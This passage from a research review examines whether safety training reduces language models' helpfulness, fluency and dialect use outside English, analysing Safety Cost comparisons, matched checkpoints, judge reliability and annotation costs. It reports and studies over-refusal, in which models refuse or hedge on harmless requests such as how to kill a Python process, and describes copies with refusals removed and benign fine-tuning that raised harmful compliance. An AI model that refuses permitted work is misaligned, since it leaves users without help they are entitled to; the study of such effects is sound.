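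English formality is a poor guide to languages in which politeness is part of the grammar or basic vocabulary. In Javanese, "eat" is *mangan* among friends, *nedha* in polite speech and *dhahar* when the person eating deserves particular respect. To choose the right word, a model has to infer who is speaking to whom, and about whom. Korean marks some of the same relationships in its verb endings. A reply can be fluent and accurate but still rude if it uses the wrong form. Developers could adapt Kou and colleagues' design to test for this. They would write the same request at each level of politeness and have native speakers check the replies before and after safety training.

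### Arabic dialects

Arabic provides some before-and-after evidence outside English. *AL-QASIDA* (Robinson, Abdelmoneim and colleagues, 2024) tested nine models in the dialects of eight countries. Most Arabic dialects have no standard spelling, which makes their features hard to count, so the researchers used trained classifiers. Their score multiplies the probability that a reply is in dialect by the probability that the dialect is from the right country. If the model was asked for Moroccan, a reply with a 0.9 probability of being dialect and a 0.3 probability of being Moroccan scores 0.27.

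The base versions of Cohere's Command-R and Command-R+ kept to the user's dialect better than the finished versions did. Three of the four researchers work at Cohere, so they had no obvious reason to want this result. But the base and finished versions of Llama 3.1 were both among the best models at keeping to the dialect, so post-training doesn't always have this effect. The comparison has the same weakness as the English one, because a base model may just be continuing the user's text in the user's dialect. The researchers removed exact copies of the request, but a continuation in new words would still count as keeping to the dialect.

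The finished models could often write in dialect better than they did by default. Robinson and colleagues found that showing a model a few examples of a dialect improved its use of that dialect, and that it wrote no less fluently when it used the dialect. When a model failed, it usually replied in Modern Standard Arabic rather than in the wrong dialect.

In *Can Dialects Be Steered Like Languages?*, Elozeiri, Abassy and colleagues (2026) got two finished Arabic models to write in dialect without further training. They recorded each model's internal activity on matching sentences in a dialect and in Modern Standard Arabic, averaged the difference, and added it to the model's activity as it wrote. The models then wrote in dialect even when replying to standard Arabic. One model needed steering only for the first 10 to 20 word pieces and then continued in the dialect without it. Stronger steering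 towards Moroccan Arabic made the writing worse.

These models evidently retained a good deal of dialect that they didn't use by default. But Elozeiri and colleagues didn't test base versions, and Modern Standard Arabic dominates pretraining text, so the models may have defaulted to it before any safety training.

A general quality rating can hide the problem. *Cultural Benchmarking of LLMs in Standard and Dialectal Arabic Dialogues* (2026) reports that an automatic judge gave one Arabic model 0.716 out of 1 for replies that were supposed to be in a particular country's dialect, but language identification software recognised the requested dialect in only 18.6% of them. The true figure is probably higher, because neighbouring dialects share many sentences and software often assigns a sentence to just one of them.

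### When a change of dialect is a loss

Many people may not want a chatbot to use their dialect. Sandoval and colleagues (2025), cited by Kou and colleagues, found that Black American participants preferred mainstream English in formal settings and were more open to African American English in informal ones. Finch and colleagues (2025), cited by Mire and colleagues, found that speakers of African American English considered a chatbot that used the dialect less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one that used Standard English.

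Imitating a dialect poorly could make people dislike a model's replies more. When Kou and colleagues rewarded dialect without penalising excess, the model's Singlish replies used the trained features 2.59 times as densely as the user did. A higher convergence ratio can therefore mean a worse reply, and a lower one doesn't necessarily mean the model has lost capability.

A model gets worse if it understands a dialect less well, whatever speakers prefer. It also gets worse if it can no longer write the dialect on request, because some users want that option. Whether a change in the variety it uses by default makes it worse depends on what speakers want and whether they can comfortably read the standard variety. Most speakers of African American English read Standard English every day, but Robinson and colleagues point out that many Arabic speakers with little schooling are not proficient in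 Modern Standard Arabic. A model that stops answering in dialect becomes harder for them to use.

How easily a user can change the default also matters. An *AL-QASIDA* researcher needed 14 turns of conversation to get ChatGPT to reply in Egyptian Arabic. A model like that can write the dialect, but few users would persist long enough to benefit. Developers could test for this before and after safety training by asking for a dialect once in each conversation and counting how often the next reply uses it.

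## Whether safety training is the cause

Suppose a model answers questions about pesticides less helpfully in Thai after its developer finishes training it. The developer may have taught it to refuse too readily. But the same training probably included a lot of English text and some translated text, and either could have damaged the model's Thai. Any further training can also make a model forget things. The model may also never have answered such questions well in Thai.

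These explanations make different predictions, and they call for different remedies:

| Possible cause | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| The content of the safety examples | The loss disappears if ordinary examples in the same language replace the safety examples |
| English-heavy or translated training text | The loss survives that swap, but disappears if native speakers write the examples |
| Further training in general | The loss appears whatever the examples contain |
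| Weakness already present in the language | The model did just as badly before |

### Weakness that was already there

Someone who tests only a finished model can mistake a weakness that predates safety training for damage caused by it. *The Language Barrier* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2024) gives an early example with Llama 2. Before any training to follow instructions, the model gave relevant replies to 33.0% of harmful requests in well-resourced languages and 24.8% in low-resource ones such as Hausa, Igbo and Urdu. For Meta's finished chat version, the figures were 90.8% and 36.8%. The model improved in both groups, but the gap grew from 8 points to 54 because post-training helped the low-resource languages much less.

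Shen and colleagues then ran their own safety training on data translated equally into all the languages. Supervised fine-tuning cut the rate of harmful answers by 20 points in well-resourced languages and by about 10 in low-resource ones. Reinforcement learning did worse because the model that scored the answers picked the better of two answers only 49.4% of the time in low-resource languages, no better than chance. The researchers blame a shortage of pretraining text.

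*TukaBench* (2026) reports a similar problem in newer models. Models often refused nearly half of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones overall, but the clearest increase in African languages was in the share of off-target or incoherent answers. Those answers look more like a result of weak command of the language than of excessive caution, but the comparison doesn't include versions of the models from before safety training.

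### Safety Cost in four model families

Yoon and colleagues deal with existing weakness by comparing two versions of the same model on the same request. One is the released model. The other is a copy with its refusal behaviour removed, which stands in for the model as it would have been without safety training. For a language *L*, the Safety Cost is the probability that a judge finds the copy's answer more helpful:

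$$\text{Cost}_L = P(M_{\text{without}} \succ M_{\text{with}} \mid L)$$

The judge is GPT-5-mini, instructed to prefer the answer that gives the user more of what they asked for and to give no credit for refusing.

The researchers took 100 harmless but dangerous-sounding requests, such as how to kill a Python process, from each of three collections (XSTest, OR-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard). GPT-4o translated them into five other languages. The judge saw each pair of answers once in each order. The table gives the average Safety Cost over the three collections. Qwen3's optional reasoning mode was off.

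| Language | Gemma-3 27B | Qwen2.5 72B | Llama-3.3 70B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 17.5 | 28.4 | 50.1 | 57.4 |
| Chinese | 33.6 | 34.0 | 44.1 | 55.6 |
| Vietnamese | 37.6 | 40.0 | 51.9 | 47.0 |
| Arabic | 36.9 | 41.4 | 54.7 | 44.1 |
| Korean | 37.6 | 40.6 | 53.9 | 43.8 |
| Thai | 38.6 | 40.9 | 48.9 | 45.0 |
| Average outside English | 36.8 | 39.4 | 50.7 | 47.1 |

Yoon and colleagues conclude that safety consistently disadvantages people who use other languages more than English speakers. That is true of Gemma-3, where the average outside English is 19.3 points higher than in English, and of Qwen2.5, where it is 10.9 points higher. But the difference is 0.6 points in Llama-3.3, and in Qwen3 the average outside English is 10.3 points lower.

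A Safety Cost of 50 means that the two versions are equally helpful, because the study counts a tie as half a win for each. It uses the scoring of a benchmark called Arena-Hard, which treats ties this way, as *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) explains. Yoon and colleagues also report the released model's win rate as exactly 100% minus the Safety Cost. If a tie counted for neither model, a Safety Cost of 40 could still be a loss, since the released model might have won 30% of the pairs and tied the rest.

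By that standard, the judge preferred the released Gemma-3 and Qwen2.5 to their copies in every language. Gemma-3's Safety Cost was highest in Ukrainian, which the study reports separately, but even there it was only 44.7. So for these two families, what the study calls a higher cost is a smaller lead for the released model. The judge preferred the copies only in parts of the data, such as OR-Bench-Hard, where Gemma-3's Safety Cost was 54.0 in Vietnamese and 53.0 in Arabic.

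The released model probably does better on helpfulness, despite refusing more, because removing the refusals damaged the copy. On a set of ordinary multilingual tests, Gemma-3's copy averaged 62.2%, compared with 66.0% for the released model. This damage can't explain the gap between languages, because it was slightly greater outside English, which would lower the Safety Cost there.

Answer length is a more likely explanation for the gap. In English, the Gemma-3 copy's answers were typically 29% shorter than the released model's, while in the other five languages they were about the same length. A judge that rewards completeness would therefore mark the copy down most in English, and safety training would seem to reduce quality least there. When Yoon and colleagues kept only pairs of similar length, the gap shrank from 19.3 to 13.3 points in Gemma-3 and from 10.9 to 8.0 in Qwen2.5. They conclude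 that length doesn't explain most of the gap. But they counted two answers as similar if one was at least two-thirds as long as the other, so the typical English pair still qualified, and length may explain more of the gap than they think.

Their best evidence that safety training is involved comes from repeating the comparison on 300 ordinary requests. The gap fell to 6.2 points in Gemma-3 and vanished in Qwen2.5 (−0.1), which is hard to explain if the copies were simply worse in some languages than in others. But the models were told to be concise in the main test and not in this one, which matters if response length contributes to the gap. Also, for Chinese, Qwen2.5's gap was larger on ordinary requests (7.1) than on sensitive ones (5.6).

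The study also describes a "double penalty", in which people get weaker protection as well as less help. The model families with the gap show little sign of this double penalty. Removing Gemma-3's refusals raised its share of unsafe answers by 78 percentage points in English and by 76 to 79 points in the other languages, so safety training provided about equal protection in all of them.

### Losses with and without a refusal

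The most obvious loss of capability from safety training is over-refusal, where a model refuses a harmless request that it may be able to answer. On OR-Bench-Hard, Gemma-3 refused 22% of the requests in English and between 33% and 53% in the other five languages, while its copy refused none.

Refusals explain much less of the Safety Cost on the other two collections. On OR-Bench, Gemma-3 refused 1% of requests in English and 5% to 8% in the other languages, yet its Safety Cost was 7.5 in English and between 24.3 and 33.0 in the others. On XSTest, it refused fewer requests in Korean than in English (11% against 15%), but its Safety Cost was still 17 points higher in Korean. Most of the difference must come from pairs in which both versions answered.

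One of the printed examples shows how slight such a difference can be. When asked in English how to test security cameras, the released Qwen2.5 listed 10 checks and the copy listed 14. The judge found the longer list slightly better, but nothing in the shorter answer looks like caution.

Yoon and colleagues had GPT-4.1 label the judge's reasons when both versions had answered. Practical detail and breadth of coverage came up most often, followed by accuracy and clear structure. Yoon and colleagues conclude that safety training suppresses information. The labels don't quite show that, because they record why the winning answer won, whichever version wrote it, and the judge had instructions to look for specific and complete answers. The two versions do differ in ways that a count of refusals would miss, but it is less certain that safety training makes the released model leave out information.

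*How I Aligned Your Model* provides separate evidence of partial refusals from a real before-and-after comparison. The researchers fine-tuned finished models on refusals and helpful answers in 44 languages, mixed with general instruction data, then applied preference optimisation. The table shows how often three of the models refused harmless requests, in English and on average across 60 languages.

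| Model | English: before | After fine-tuning | After preference optimisation | 60 languages: before | After fine-tuning | After preference optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3 7B | 10.3% | 10.3% | 10.1% | 2.7% | 28.4% | 19.8% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 6.4% | 6.4% | 5.8% | 4.5% | 14.1% | 5.3% |
| Apertus 8B | 20.8% | 10.2% | 6.2% | 10.3% | 13.4% | 6.3% |

Over-refusal in Olmo-3 rose about tenfold across the 60 languages, but a developer who tested it only in English would have reported no change. In Llama-3.1, nearly all of the increase disappeared after preference optimisation, so the model had not lost the ability to answer.

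When a second judge checked a sample of the Llama and Apertus answers and counted only full refusals, most of the increase in refusals from fine-tuning disappeared, because the models had mostly hedged or answered in part. This supports the idea that a count of full refusals misses some of the loss. The exact rates are less certain, because the safety experts who reviewed the requests agreed that they were harmless in only 65% of cases, so some of the refusals were presumably right.

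### Two models trained alike

A finished model with its refusals removed has still had safety training, so Yoon and colleagues also trained two versions of Qwen3-8B-Base. Both learned from the same 60,000 instruction examples, divided equally among the six languages. One also learned from 20,000 English safety examples, and the other from another 20,000 ordinary examples in the same six languages. Such pairs are called matched checkpoints. The table compares their Safety Cost with that of the larger Qwen3 model and its copy.

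| Language | Matched checkpoints, 8B | Released Qwen3 32B and its copy |
|---|---|---|
| English | 57.9 | 57.4 |
| Chinese | 41.5 | 55.6 |
| Vietnamese | 43.8 | 47.0 |
| Arabic | 41.4 | 44.1 |
| Thai | 39.5 | 45.0 |
| Average outside English | 41.6 | 47.9 |

Safety training made the model less helpful in English, but the judge preferred the safety-trained version in every other language, which is the reverse of the study's headline finding. Yoon and colleagues didn't expect to reproduce the Gemma-3 pattern, since Qwen3 was already the exception among the four families. They wanted to know whether two ways of measuring Safety Cost would agree within one family, and they roughly do, except in Chinese. Still, the cleanest test in the study doesn't support the claim that Safety Cost is higher in other languages than in English.

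Their explanation is that safety behaviour learned in English only partly carries over to other languages, so people who use those languages avoid the loss of helpfulness but also miss the protection. If this were the only cause, the two versions would be about equally helpful outside English and the Safety Cost would be near 50. This would explain why there is no loss, but not why there is an apparent gain of eight points.

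The gain could be noise. The judge compared only 300 pairs per language, once each. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) calculates that even with 500 prompts, a single judge can't reliably detect a difference in win rate of less than 10.1 points. Three of the four languages have win rates closer than that to 50%. However, all four are on the same side of 50%, and the 16-point gap between English and the rest is harder to explain as noise.

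If the gain is real, it may come from a difference in the other training data. The version without safety examples saw a third more multilingual instruction data. That should have helped it, but the researchers had filled gaps in some languages with templated and translated text, and more of that text may have made its answers worse. The gain may also come from examples in the safety data that teach a model not to refuse harmless requests, which is close to what the test measures. Nobody has checked either possibility.

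The study also does not report refusal rates for the two versions in any language, so the idea that the safety behaviour fails to engage is untested in the comparison that matters most. The evidence from the released Qwen3 32B is mixed. It gave unsafe answers to 3.5% to 10.2% of harmful requests in languages other than English, compared with 6.7% in English, so its safety behaviour clearly does engage. In reasoning mode, it refused 17% of the harmless requests in OR-Bench-Hard in English, but 9% in Korean and 10% in Thai, which fits that idea better.

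The researchers left Korean out because both trained versions often produced short, template-like text with broken word spacing. That was reasonable for a study of Safety Cost, since a judge can't usefully compare two broken answers. But one of those versions was trained without safety examples, so its Korean broke down for reasons unrelated to safety, probably including the templated text. A developer who found the same breakdown after a normal training run, with safety examples mixed in, could easily have blamed the safety examples.

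The scarcest language left in the comparison is Thai, which has far more text and tests than Hausa or Khmer.

### What the rest of the training does

*How I Aligned Your Model* comes close to separating the effects of safety data from those of general instruction data. The researchers trained some pretrained models on the safety data both with and without the general data, which made up about three-quarters of the full mixture. The table gives scores on exam questions and school arithmetic, both in English.

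| Pretrained model | Exam: before | Safety and general data | Safety data only | Arithmetic: before | Safety and general data | Safety data only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 60.1 | 59.1 | 52.6 | 49.9 | 45.2 | 44.7 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 54.1 | 57.7 | 63.4 | 67.6 | 58.0 | 66.8 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 45.1 | – | 52.8 | 56.0 | – | 56.3 |
| Olmo-3 7B | 61.7 | – | 61.3 | 75.4 | – | 80.8 |
| Qwen3.5 | 82.2 | – | 82.6 | 85.1 | – | 89.5 |

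Safety data alone lowered arithmetic scores by more than a point in only one of the five models. In Apertus 1.5, arithmetic fell by 9.6 points with the general data included and by 0.8 with safety data alone, so the general data seems to have caused the drop. In the original Apertus, however, arithmetic fell by about five points either way, and the exam score fell much more with safety data alone. Some of the gains in other models probably come from learning to answer in the expected form, since about half of the safety examples are helpful answers to harmless requests.

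When the researchers applied the full mixture to finished models, arithmetic scores fell by 7 to 16 points. They suspect the quality of the general data caused the drop. They may be right, but they can't tell because they never trained a model on the general data alone.

Krasnodębska and colleagues varied the language of the refusal examples instead. When their smaller model learned to refuse from English examples only, the share of its replies in the user's language fell by nearly 40% in German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. Its exam scores in German and Czech changed by less than half a point (the exam doesn't cover the other two). This suggests that the English text caused the drop, but training on all 12 languages also made the model stop replying in French, as described earlier. That version had 12 times as many examples, so the study can't separate the effect of the examples' language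 from the effect of their number.

Safety training methods with the same aim can also differ in how they affect general ability. Qin and colleagues report that on-policy self-distillation left average scores almost unchanged, but that general ability could deteriorate severely when they gave the teaching copy of the model a ready-made refusal instead of having it generate its own. A loss after one kind of safety training is therefore poor evidence about safety training in general.

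Training with no safety content can also change how a model handles harmful requests. For *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,000 ordinary requests and answers with the help of a language model and had them translated into eight languages. They fine-tuned six small models on one language at a time, with three seeds for each. Gemma-3 1B originally complied with 30.2% of harmful requests in English. This rose to 65.5% after training on the English examples, and to 76.8% after training on the Hindi ones instead. Gemma-3 4B became four times as likely to comply in Portuguese after training in Portuguese.

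Scores on a shortened version of the English exam questions had no consistent relation to these changes. They rose with compliance in one model and moved in the opposite direction in others. An unchanged exam score is therefore no evidence that a model's refusals are unchanged, and a change in refusals doesn't prove that safety data caused it. The main experiments were limited to models of at most four billion parameters. The exam was also in English, so the study can't show whether the changes track a loss of ability in Hindi or Irish.

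Damage to a model can also make it seem safer. After the Hindi training, Qwen3 0.6B complied with 36.5% of harmful English requests, down from 83.2%. But models of this size also complied less with harmless requests after fine-tuning, so Hawkins and colleagues suspect that the model was breaking down. It is unclear whether the unusual results for Irish come from the language or from bad data, because native speakers judged 17% of the Irish translations inaccurate, compared with at most 2% in any other language.

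### An experiment that would separate the causes

In terms of a model's score *S* in, say, Hausa, what the matched checkpoints measure is really a sum of two effects:

$$S_{\text{English safety}} - S_{\text{multilingual ordinary}} = (S_{\text{English safety}} - S_{\text{English ordinary}}) + (S_{\text{English ordinary}} - S_{\text{multilingual ordinary}})$$

The first bracket is the effect of safety content and the second is the effect of using English. Yoon and colleagues have no version trained on ordinary English examples, so they can't split the sum. Adding that version would be the most useful single improvement to their design. Five versions, each starting from the same model and the same 60,000 shared examples, would separate all the causes:

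| Extra 20,000 examples | Compare with | The difference shows the effect of |
|---|---|---|
| English safety examples | Ordinary English examples | Safety content |
| Ordinary English examples | The same examples translated into the tested languages | English text |
| The translated examples | Similar examples by native writers | Translated text |
| The examples by native writers | No extra examples | Further training in general |

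The score of the version with no extra examples shows how weak the model already was. The ordinary English answers should be about as long and as well written as the safety answers, or a judge may reward the better prose.

Each version should be tested on three kinds of request. Harmful requests in Hausa would show whether the safety training had any effect in that language. Harmless requests that sound dangerous would show over-refusal and hedging, and ordinary requests would show whether answers got worse in general. If safety content is the cause, most of the loss should appear on the sensitive requests. Hausa speakers should check the answers for helpfulness, fluency, register and dialect.

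Detecting a difference of about six points would take 11 runs of each version, or 55 in all, if training varies as much between seeds as it did in the Greek study. This is less work than it sounds, because each of Yoon and colleagues' runs took only 156 training steps on eight graphics processors. Finding a starting model is probably harder, because it must already write decent Hausa. Otherwise the researchers will have to discard Hausa, as Yoon and colleagues discarded Korean.

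Even a clear result would apply only to the recipe and model tested. To show how much safety training reduced a released model's performance, its developer would have to repeat the production training run with ordinary English examples in place of the safety examples, and publish both versions' scores in each language.

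## What human judgement costs, and whether automatic judges can replace it

A developer can test whether safety training has made a model's Hausa less fluent by showing native speakers pairs of answers, one from before the training and one from after, and asking which reads better. If the training did no harm, speakers should choose the old model's answer about half the time. If the developer allows a margin of five points above half, it has to show that speakers prefer the old model's answer in fewer than 55% of pairs.

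The sample-size formula given earlier also applies here, with 0.25 in place of churn. At the same 5% risk of error and 80% chance of passing, it gives 619 pairs if speakers never call a pair equal. If they call a third of the pairs equal, as the Norwegian readers did with the two closest models, and a tie counts as half a win, about 413 pairs are enough.

### The price of one claim

The annotation hours in the Norwegian study work out to three to four minutes a pair. At that pace, one reader needs 31 to 41 hours for 619 pairs, and three readers need 93 to 124 hours in total. The formula requires only one reader, but with three the developer can take a majority vote and see how often speakers disagree.

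Only 17 of the 51 benchmarks that Uppadhyay and colleagues audited disclose what they paid people. Two Indian studies do, and both hired through Karya, a company that offers data work to people across India, many in rural and marginalised communities. Watts, Gumma and colleagues (2024), in *PARIKSHA*, paid 10 rupees for each item, which took about five minutes, and describe this as several times the minimum wage. Hamna, Bhat and colleagues (2025), in *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up*, paid 20 rupees for each evaluation. At these rates, having three readers judge each of 619 pairs, or 1,857 judgements in all, would cost between 18,570 and 37,140 rupees in wages, or roughly $220 to $440 at 85 rupees to the dollar. Writing the 619 requests would add about $70 at the 10 rupees Hamna and colleagues paid for each of theirs.

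Wages are higher in many other countries. At an assumed $30 an hour, the 93 to 124 hours would cost about $2,800 to $3,700, and the same test in 50 languages up to $186,000. That is still little compared with the cost of training a large model, so wages alone can't explain why developers rarely publish such tests.

Stronger claims require many more pairs. Halving the margin to 2.5 points takes 2,474 pairs. If speakers actually prefer the old model 52% of the time, the developer needs about 1,700 pairs to show that the figure is below 55%. To support a claim about register or dialect, the developer needs to ask readers a separate question, and often needs different readers.

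### Finding people who can judge

Some languages have too few speakers to provide 93 hours of judgement, even if there is money to pay for it. About 30 people can communicate in Livonian, and Purason and colleagues report that none of them is a native speaker. Getting three judgements on each of 619 pairs would take three to four hours from every one of them, to test one claim about one model. Without native speakers, it is also unclear what standard they would judge against. Purason and colleagues relied on fluent speakers instead.

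They found their raters through social media and direct contact and collected no personal data, so nobody can check how well the raters knew the language or which dialect they spoke. They also left out questions that needed expert knowledge, because few speakers would have it. That was sensible, but it means a test like theirs can't cover detailed questions about medicine or law, where safety training might well change the answers.

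Hausa has tens of millions of speakers, so the work is more in preparing annotators than in finding them. Watts and colleagues ran a pilot and rewrote their guidelines before the main study, and some annotators still found it hard to decide what counted as a hallucination (a made-up fact). For Hamna and colleagues, Karya trained the workers, reviewed everything they wrote and sent it back with comments. Five health organisations advised on the questions without payment. The price per item does not include the pilot, the training, the review or the advice.

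Speakers also disagree with each other. In the study by Watts and colleagues, three native speakers chose between the same two answers, and their agreement averaged 0.54 on the kappa scale, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Experts disagree too. The three Icelandic specialists who checked test items for Ingimundarson and colleagues had agreement scores between 0.22 and 0.74, depending on the test.

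Careless reading makes it easier to claim that safety training caused no loss. If readers choose at random half the time, a real preference of 60 to 40 for the old model shows up as 55 to 45. A developer can guard against this by mixing in pairs where one answer contains obvious translationese and reporting how often the readers caught it.

Someone also has to decide whose Hausa or Kannada counts as fluent. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) points out that people judge text differently when they don't know its dialect, and recommends that researchers document which population their raters represent. Only eight of the 51 benchmarks in the audit describe their annotators' backgrounds. The 15 people who wrote questions for Hamna and colleagues were between 19 and 36, all but one had studied beyond high school, and all used chatbots regularly. They may be typical users,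 but they can't represent older villagers who expect more respectful forms. A developer could recruit both groups and report their judgements separately, though each group would then need its own 619 pairs.

### Two community evaluations in India

Watts and colleagues collected about 90,000 human judgements of 30 models in ten Indian languages. Native speakers wrote 20 questions in each language, half of them about local culture. Workers read the answers on a smartphone without seeing the models' names, and recorded a spoken reason for each choice between two answers. To check consistency, the researchers repeated a tenth of the pairs with the order reversed, and on average more than 90% of the verdicts stayed the same. Karya paid the workers about 910,000 rupees ($11,000) in total, if it paid for every judgement separately.

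The study can't support a no-loss claim, because it spread its judgements over so many models. It compared each pair of models on only 20 questions in each language, which by the formula above supports a margin of 28 points. The same budget would have been ample for comparing two versions of one model.

Hamna and colleagues first interviewed the five health organisations to find out what people want to know. They turned the answers into topics and had native speakers of Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam write 270 questions in each language. In one, someone with dengue asks whether it is true that eating papaya leaves helps. In another, a woman who had a Caesarean six years ago hopes for a normal delivery next time. A group of 23 native speakers then rated three models' answers and compared them in pairs. With 270 pairs per language, this design supports a margin of 7.6 points. *UPDESH* (2025)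 used the same process to collect 4,399 questions in 11 Indian languages, on education, finance and law as well as health, so the method can extend to more languages and subjects.

### How far automatic judges agree with speakers

An automatic judge is much cheaper than human raters, and researchers often use one without checking it. The survey that asks for better documentation of raters examined 33 papers that used automatic judges in multilingual or low-resource settings. Of these, 23 compared the judge with people or with known answers in at least one language, though sometimes that language was English. Eight reported no check, and three of those used the judge on text in low-resource languages.

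Recent studies that did check got conflicting results. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026) covers Bashkir, a Turkic language of Russia, and *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) covers Igbo. *M-GATE* (2026) compares groups of languages with different amounts of text. The table compares their results with those of the two Indian studies and of *TukaBench*, which covers harmful requests in African languages.

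| Language | What people and the judge assessed | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Bashkir | Grammar | Correlation 0.46 |
| Bashkir | Correctness of the language | Correlation 0.16 |
| Igbo | Answers about Igbo culture, on two criteria | Kappa 0.11 and 0.10 |
| Ten Indian languages | Which of two answers is better | Kappa 0.49 |
| Ten Indian languages | Marks for single answers | Kappa 0.31 |
| Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam | Marks for single answers | Correlation 0.13 |
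| Swahili | Answers to harmful requests | 80% of verdicts the same |
| Yoruba and Igbo | Answers to harmful requests | Under 60% |
| Low-resource group in *M-GATE* | Marks averaged over three people and three judges | Correlation about 0.8 |

The last row is the best evidence for automatic judges. Their agreement with people was no lower in low-resource languages than in well-resourced ones, and their average mark there matched the people's exactly. But the row is based on 100 items, and averaging the marks of three people and of three judges removes much of the noise that lowers the other figures. Agreement also looks better when answers vary widely in quality, as they may when they come from many models. Answers from two versions of one model vary much less.

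The Igbo result is less clear than its very low kappa suggests. The judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, gave the same mark as the human about 60% of the time. But the human gave nearly everything zero, so a program that always answered "zero" would have agreed with the human more often than the judge did. On one criterion, the human's average mark was 0.05 and the judge's was 0.57. Only one person did the marking, and another Igbo speaker might have been less strict.

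Automatic judges can be too harsh as well as too generous. In *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026), native speakers of ten African languages usually gave higher marks than GPT-5.2 did, though the difference was smaller for coherence and naturalness. The title of *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026), which had judges and reward models score the same answers in 23 languages, indicates the opposite bias. A constant bias in either direction cancels out when a developer compares two versions of a model in one language. It is a bigger problem that judges can use a narrower range of marks than people do. In Bashkir, the models' average marks ranged from 1.16 to 3.82 with native speakers but only from 1.89 to 2.89 with automatic judges, so a real loss would look smaller. The judges also ranked GPT-2, a small model from 2019, above a much newer Russian model on language, while the speakers did the reverse.

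A judge's consistency also doesn't show that it is right. *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026) had a judge mark passages in AI-written stories in five African languages three times. In Hausa, its three sets of marks matched one another at 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1, but matched the human annotators' marks at only 0.08 when the passages had to be identical and 0.20 when overlaps counted. Hamna and colleagues found something similar with two different judges, whose judgements correlated at 0.40 with each other and about 0.13 with people's. A developer therefore learns little about what Hausa speakers think from finding that a second judge agrees with the first.

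Several of these judges, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are now old, and current models may do much better in Bashkir or Igbo, but someone would have to test that in each language. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026), which released more than a million judge scores, concludes that researchers need to validate both the judge and the way they prompt it in each language.

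### The claim that reward models do no better than chance

*Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails* (Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues, 2026) reviews 207 studies and reports that reward models are right only 49% to 50% of the time in low-resource languages. If that were generally true, automatic judges would be too unreliable to use in these languages, since reward models are judges too.

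The review cites two sources for its reward-model figures. One is M-RewardBench, a set of paired answers in 23 languages, but *Lost in Translation* (2026), which tests the same languages, says that none of them is low-resource. The low-resource figure must therefore come from the other source, Shen and colleagues. In the experiment described earlier, they trained a reward model on machine translations of English preference data, and its accuracy averaged 49.4% over five low-resource languages. An extra training technique raised this to 49.9%. Accuracy was also low in well-resourced languages, at 63.3% without the technique and 65.9% with it.

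The 49% to 50% therefore describes two versions of one reward model from early 2024. Lucas and colleagues write that the result holds whatever the model's size, which this experiment can't show. They also say the number comes mainly from Shen and colleagues and needs replication. *CroCo* (2026) reports that newer reward models beat the original results on M-RewardBench, which again leaves out low-resource languages.

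### Why agreement on helpfulness isn't enough

A judge can tell whether an answer is helpful from what it says. A rough translation into English would be enough for that, but it would lose the original's word choice, politeness and dialect. A judge can therefore reach high agreement on content with little sensitivity to how the language is used. In the Norwegian study, the judge that understood Norwegian best was among the least fluent at writing it.

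People's ratings of helpfulness and naturalness can also differ. Speakers of Võro found GPT-3.5-turbo at least as helpful as the models that Purason and colleagues had adapted to the language, but they found its writing less natural. A judge that perfectly predicted their helpfulness ratings would not have detected the difference in naturalness. Simple labels reveal even less about the writing. In *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026), judges usually agreed with people more than 85% of the time on whether a model had complied with a request or refused it, though less often in Igbo. That agreement makes the judges useful for counting refusals, but their labels don't measure how well the refusals are written.

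Automatic judges can be worse at scoring helpfulness than other qualities. In the study by Hamna and colleagues, GPT-4o's helpfulness scores had the lowest correlation with people's of any criterion, at 0.09. Each quality therefore needs its own check, and none of the studies in the table checked register. The judge in the Safety Cost study had instructions to reward helpfulness, so even if its scores matched people's perfectly, they wouldn't support a claim about fluency.

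### How a judge's errors change the result

Let *p* be the share of pairs in which speakers prefer the old model, and *a* the chance that the judge makes the same choice as they do. If the judge is equally accurate whichever model they prefer, it will choose the old model in a share *q* of pairs, where

$$q-0.5=(2a-1)(p-0.5)$$

If speakers prefer the old model 60% of the time and the judge agrees with them on 60% of pairs, the judge will choose the old model only 52% of the time. With enough pairs, the new model would pass a test that allows a five-point loss, even though the real loss is ten points. If the judge agreed with speakers on only 50% of pairs, like the reward model of Shen and colleagues, almost any model would pass. Collecting more pairs makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct this error.

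Errors are worse when they favour one model. Suppose the judge agrees with speakers 90% of the time when they prefer the new model and 70% of the time when they prefer the old one. If speakers are evenly split, its overall agreement is a respectable 80%, but it chooses the old model in only 40% of pairs. If speakers prefer the old model 60% of the time, the judge chooses it 46% of the time, which makes a decline look like a small improvement.

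An automatic judge's errors will probably differ before and after a model's safety training. Developers often use a language model to score answers during the training, and if the same model or a close relative later judges the evaluation, the new version has already been trained to give answers it scores highly. Judges may also favour their own style. When Watts and colleagues used GPT-4 as the judge, it ranked itself 1.4 places higher on average than people did. But when Hamna and colleagues used the Indian model Sarvam-M as a judge, it preferred Qwen3's answers to its own. Bias can also lower the new version's score. Watts and colleagues found that both people and the judge slightly favoured longer answers, so a model that had learned to answer briefly might seem to have lost fluency when it hadn't.

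The same study suggests that an automatic judge could miss damage to grammar. When the researchers read through examples, they found GPT-4 worse than native speakers at spotting grammatical mistakes. GPT-4 also rarely rated two answers as equally bad. In pairs where people had found made-up facts in both answers, it still picked a winner 87% of the time, compared with 53% for people.

### Cheaper designs

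One way to save money is to let a judge assess thousands of pairs and have speakers check a random sample of them. The developer then corrects the speakers' result by how unusual the sample was:

$$\text{estimate}=\text{human}_{\text{sample}}+\lambda\,(\text{judge}_{\text{all}}-\text{judge}_{\text{sample}})$$

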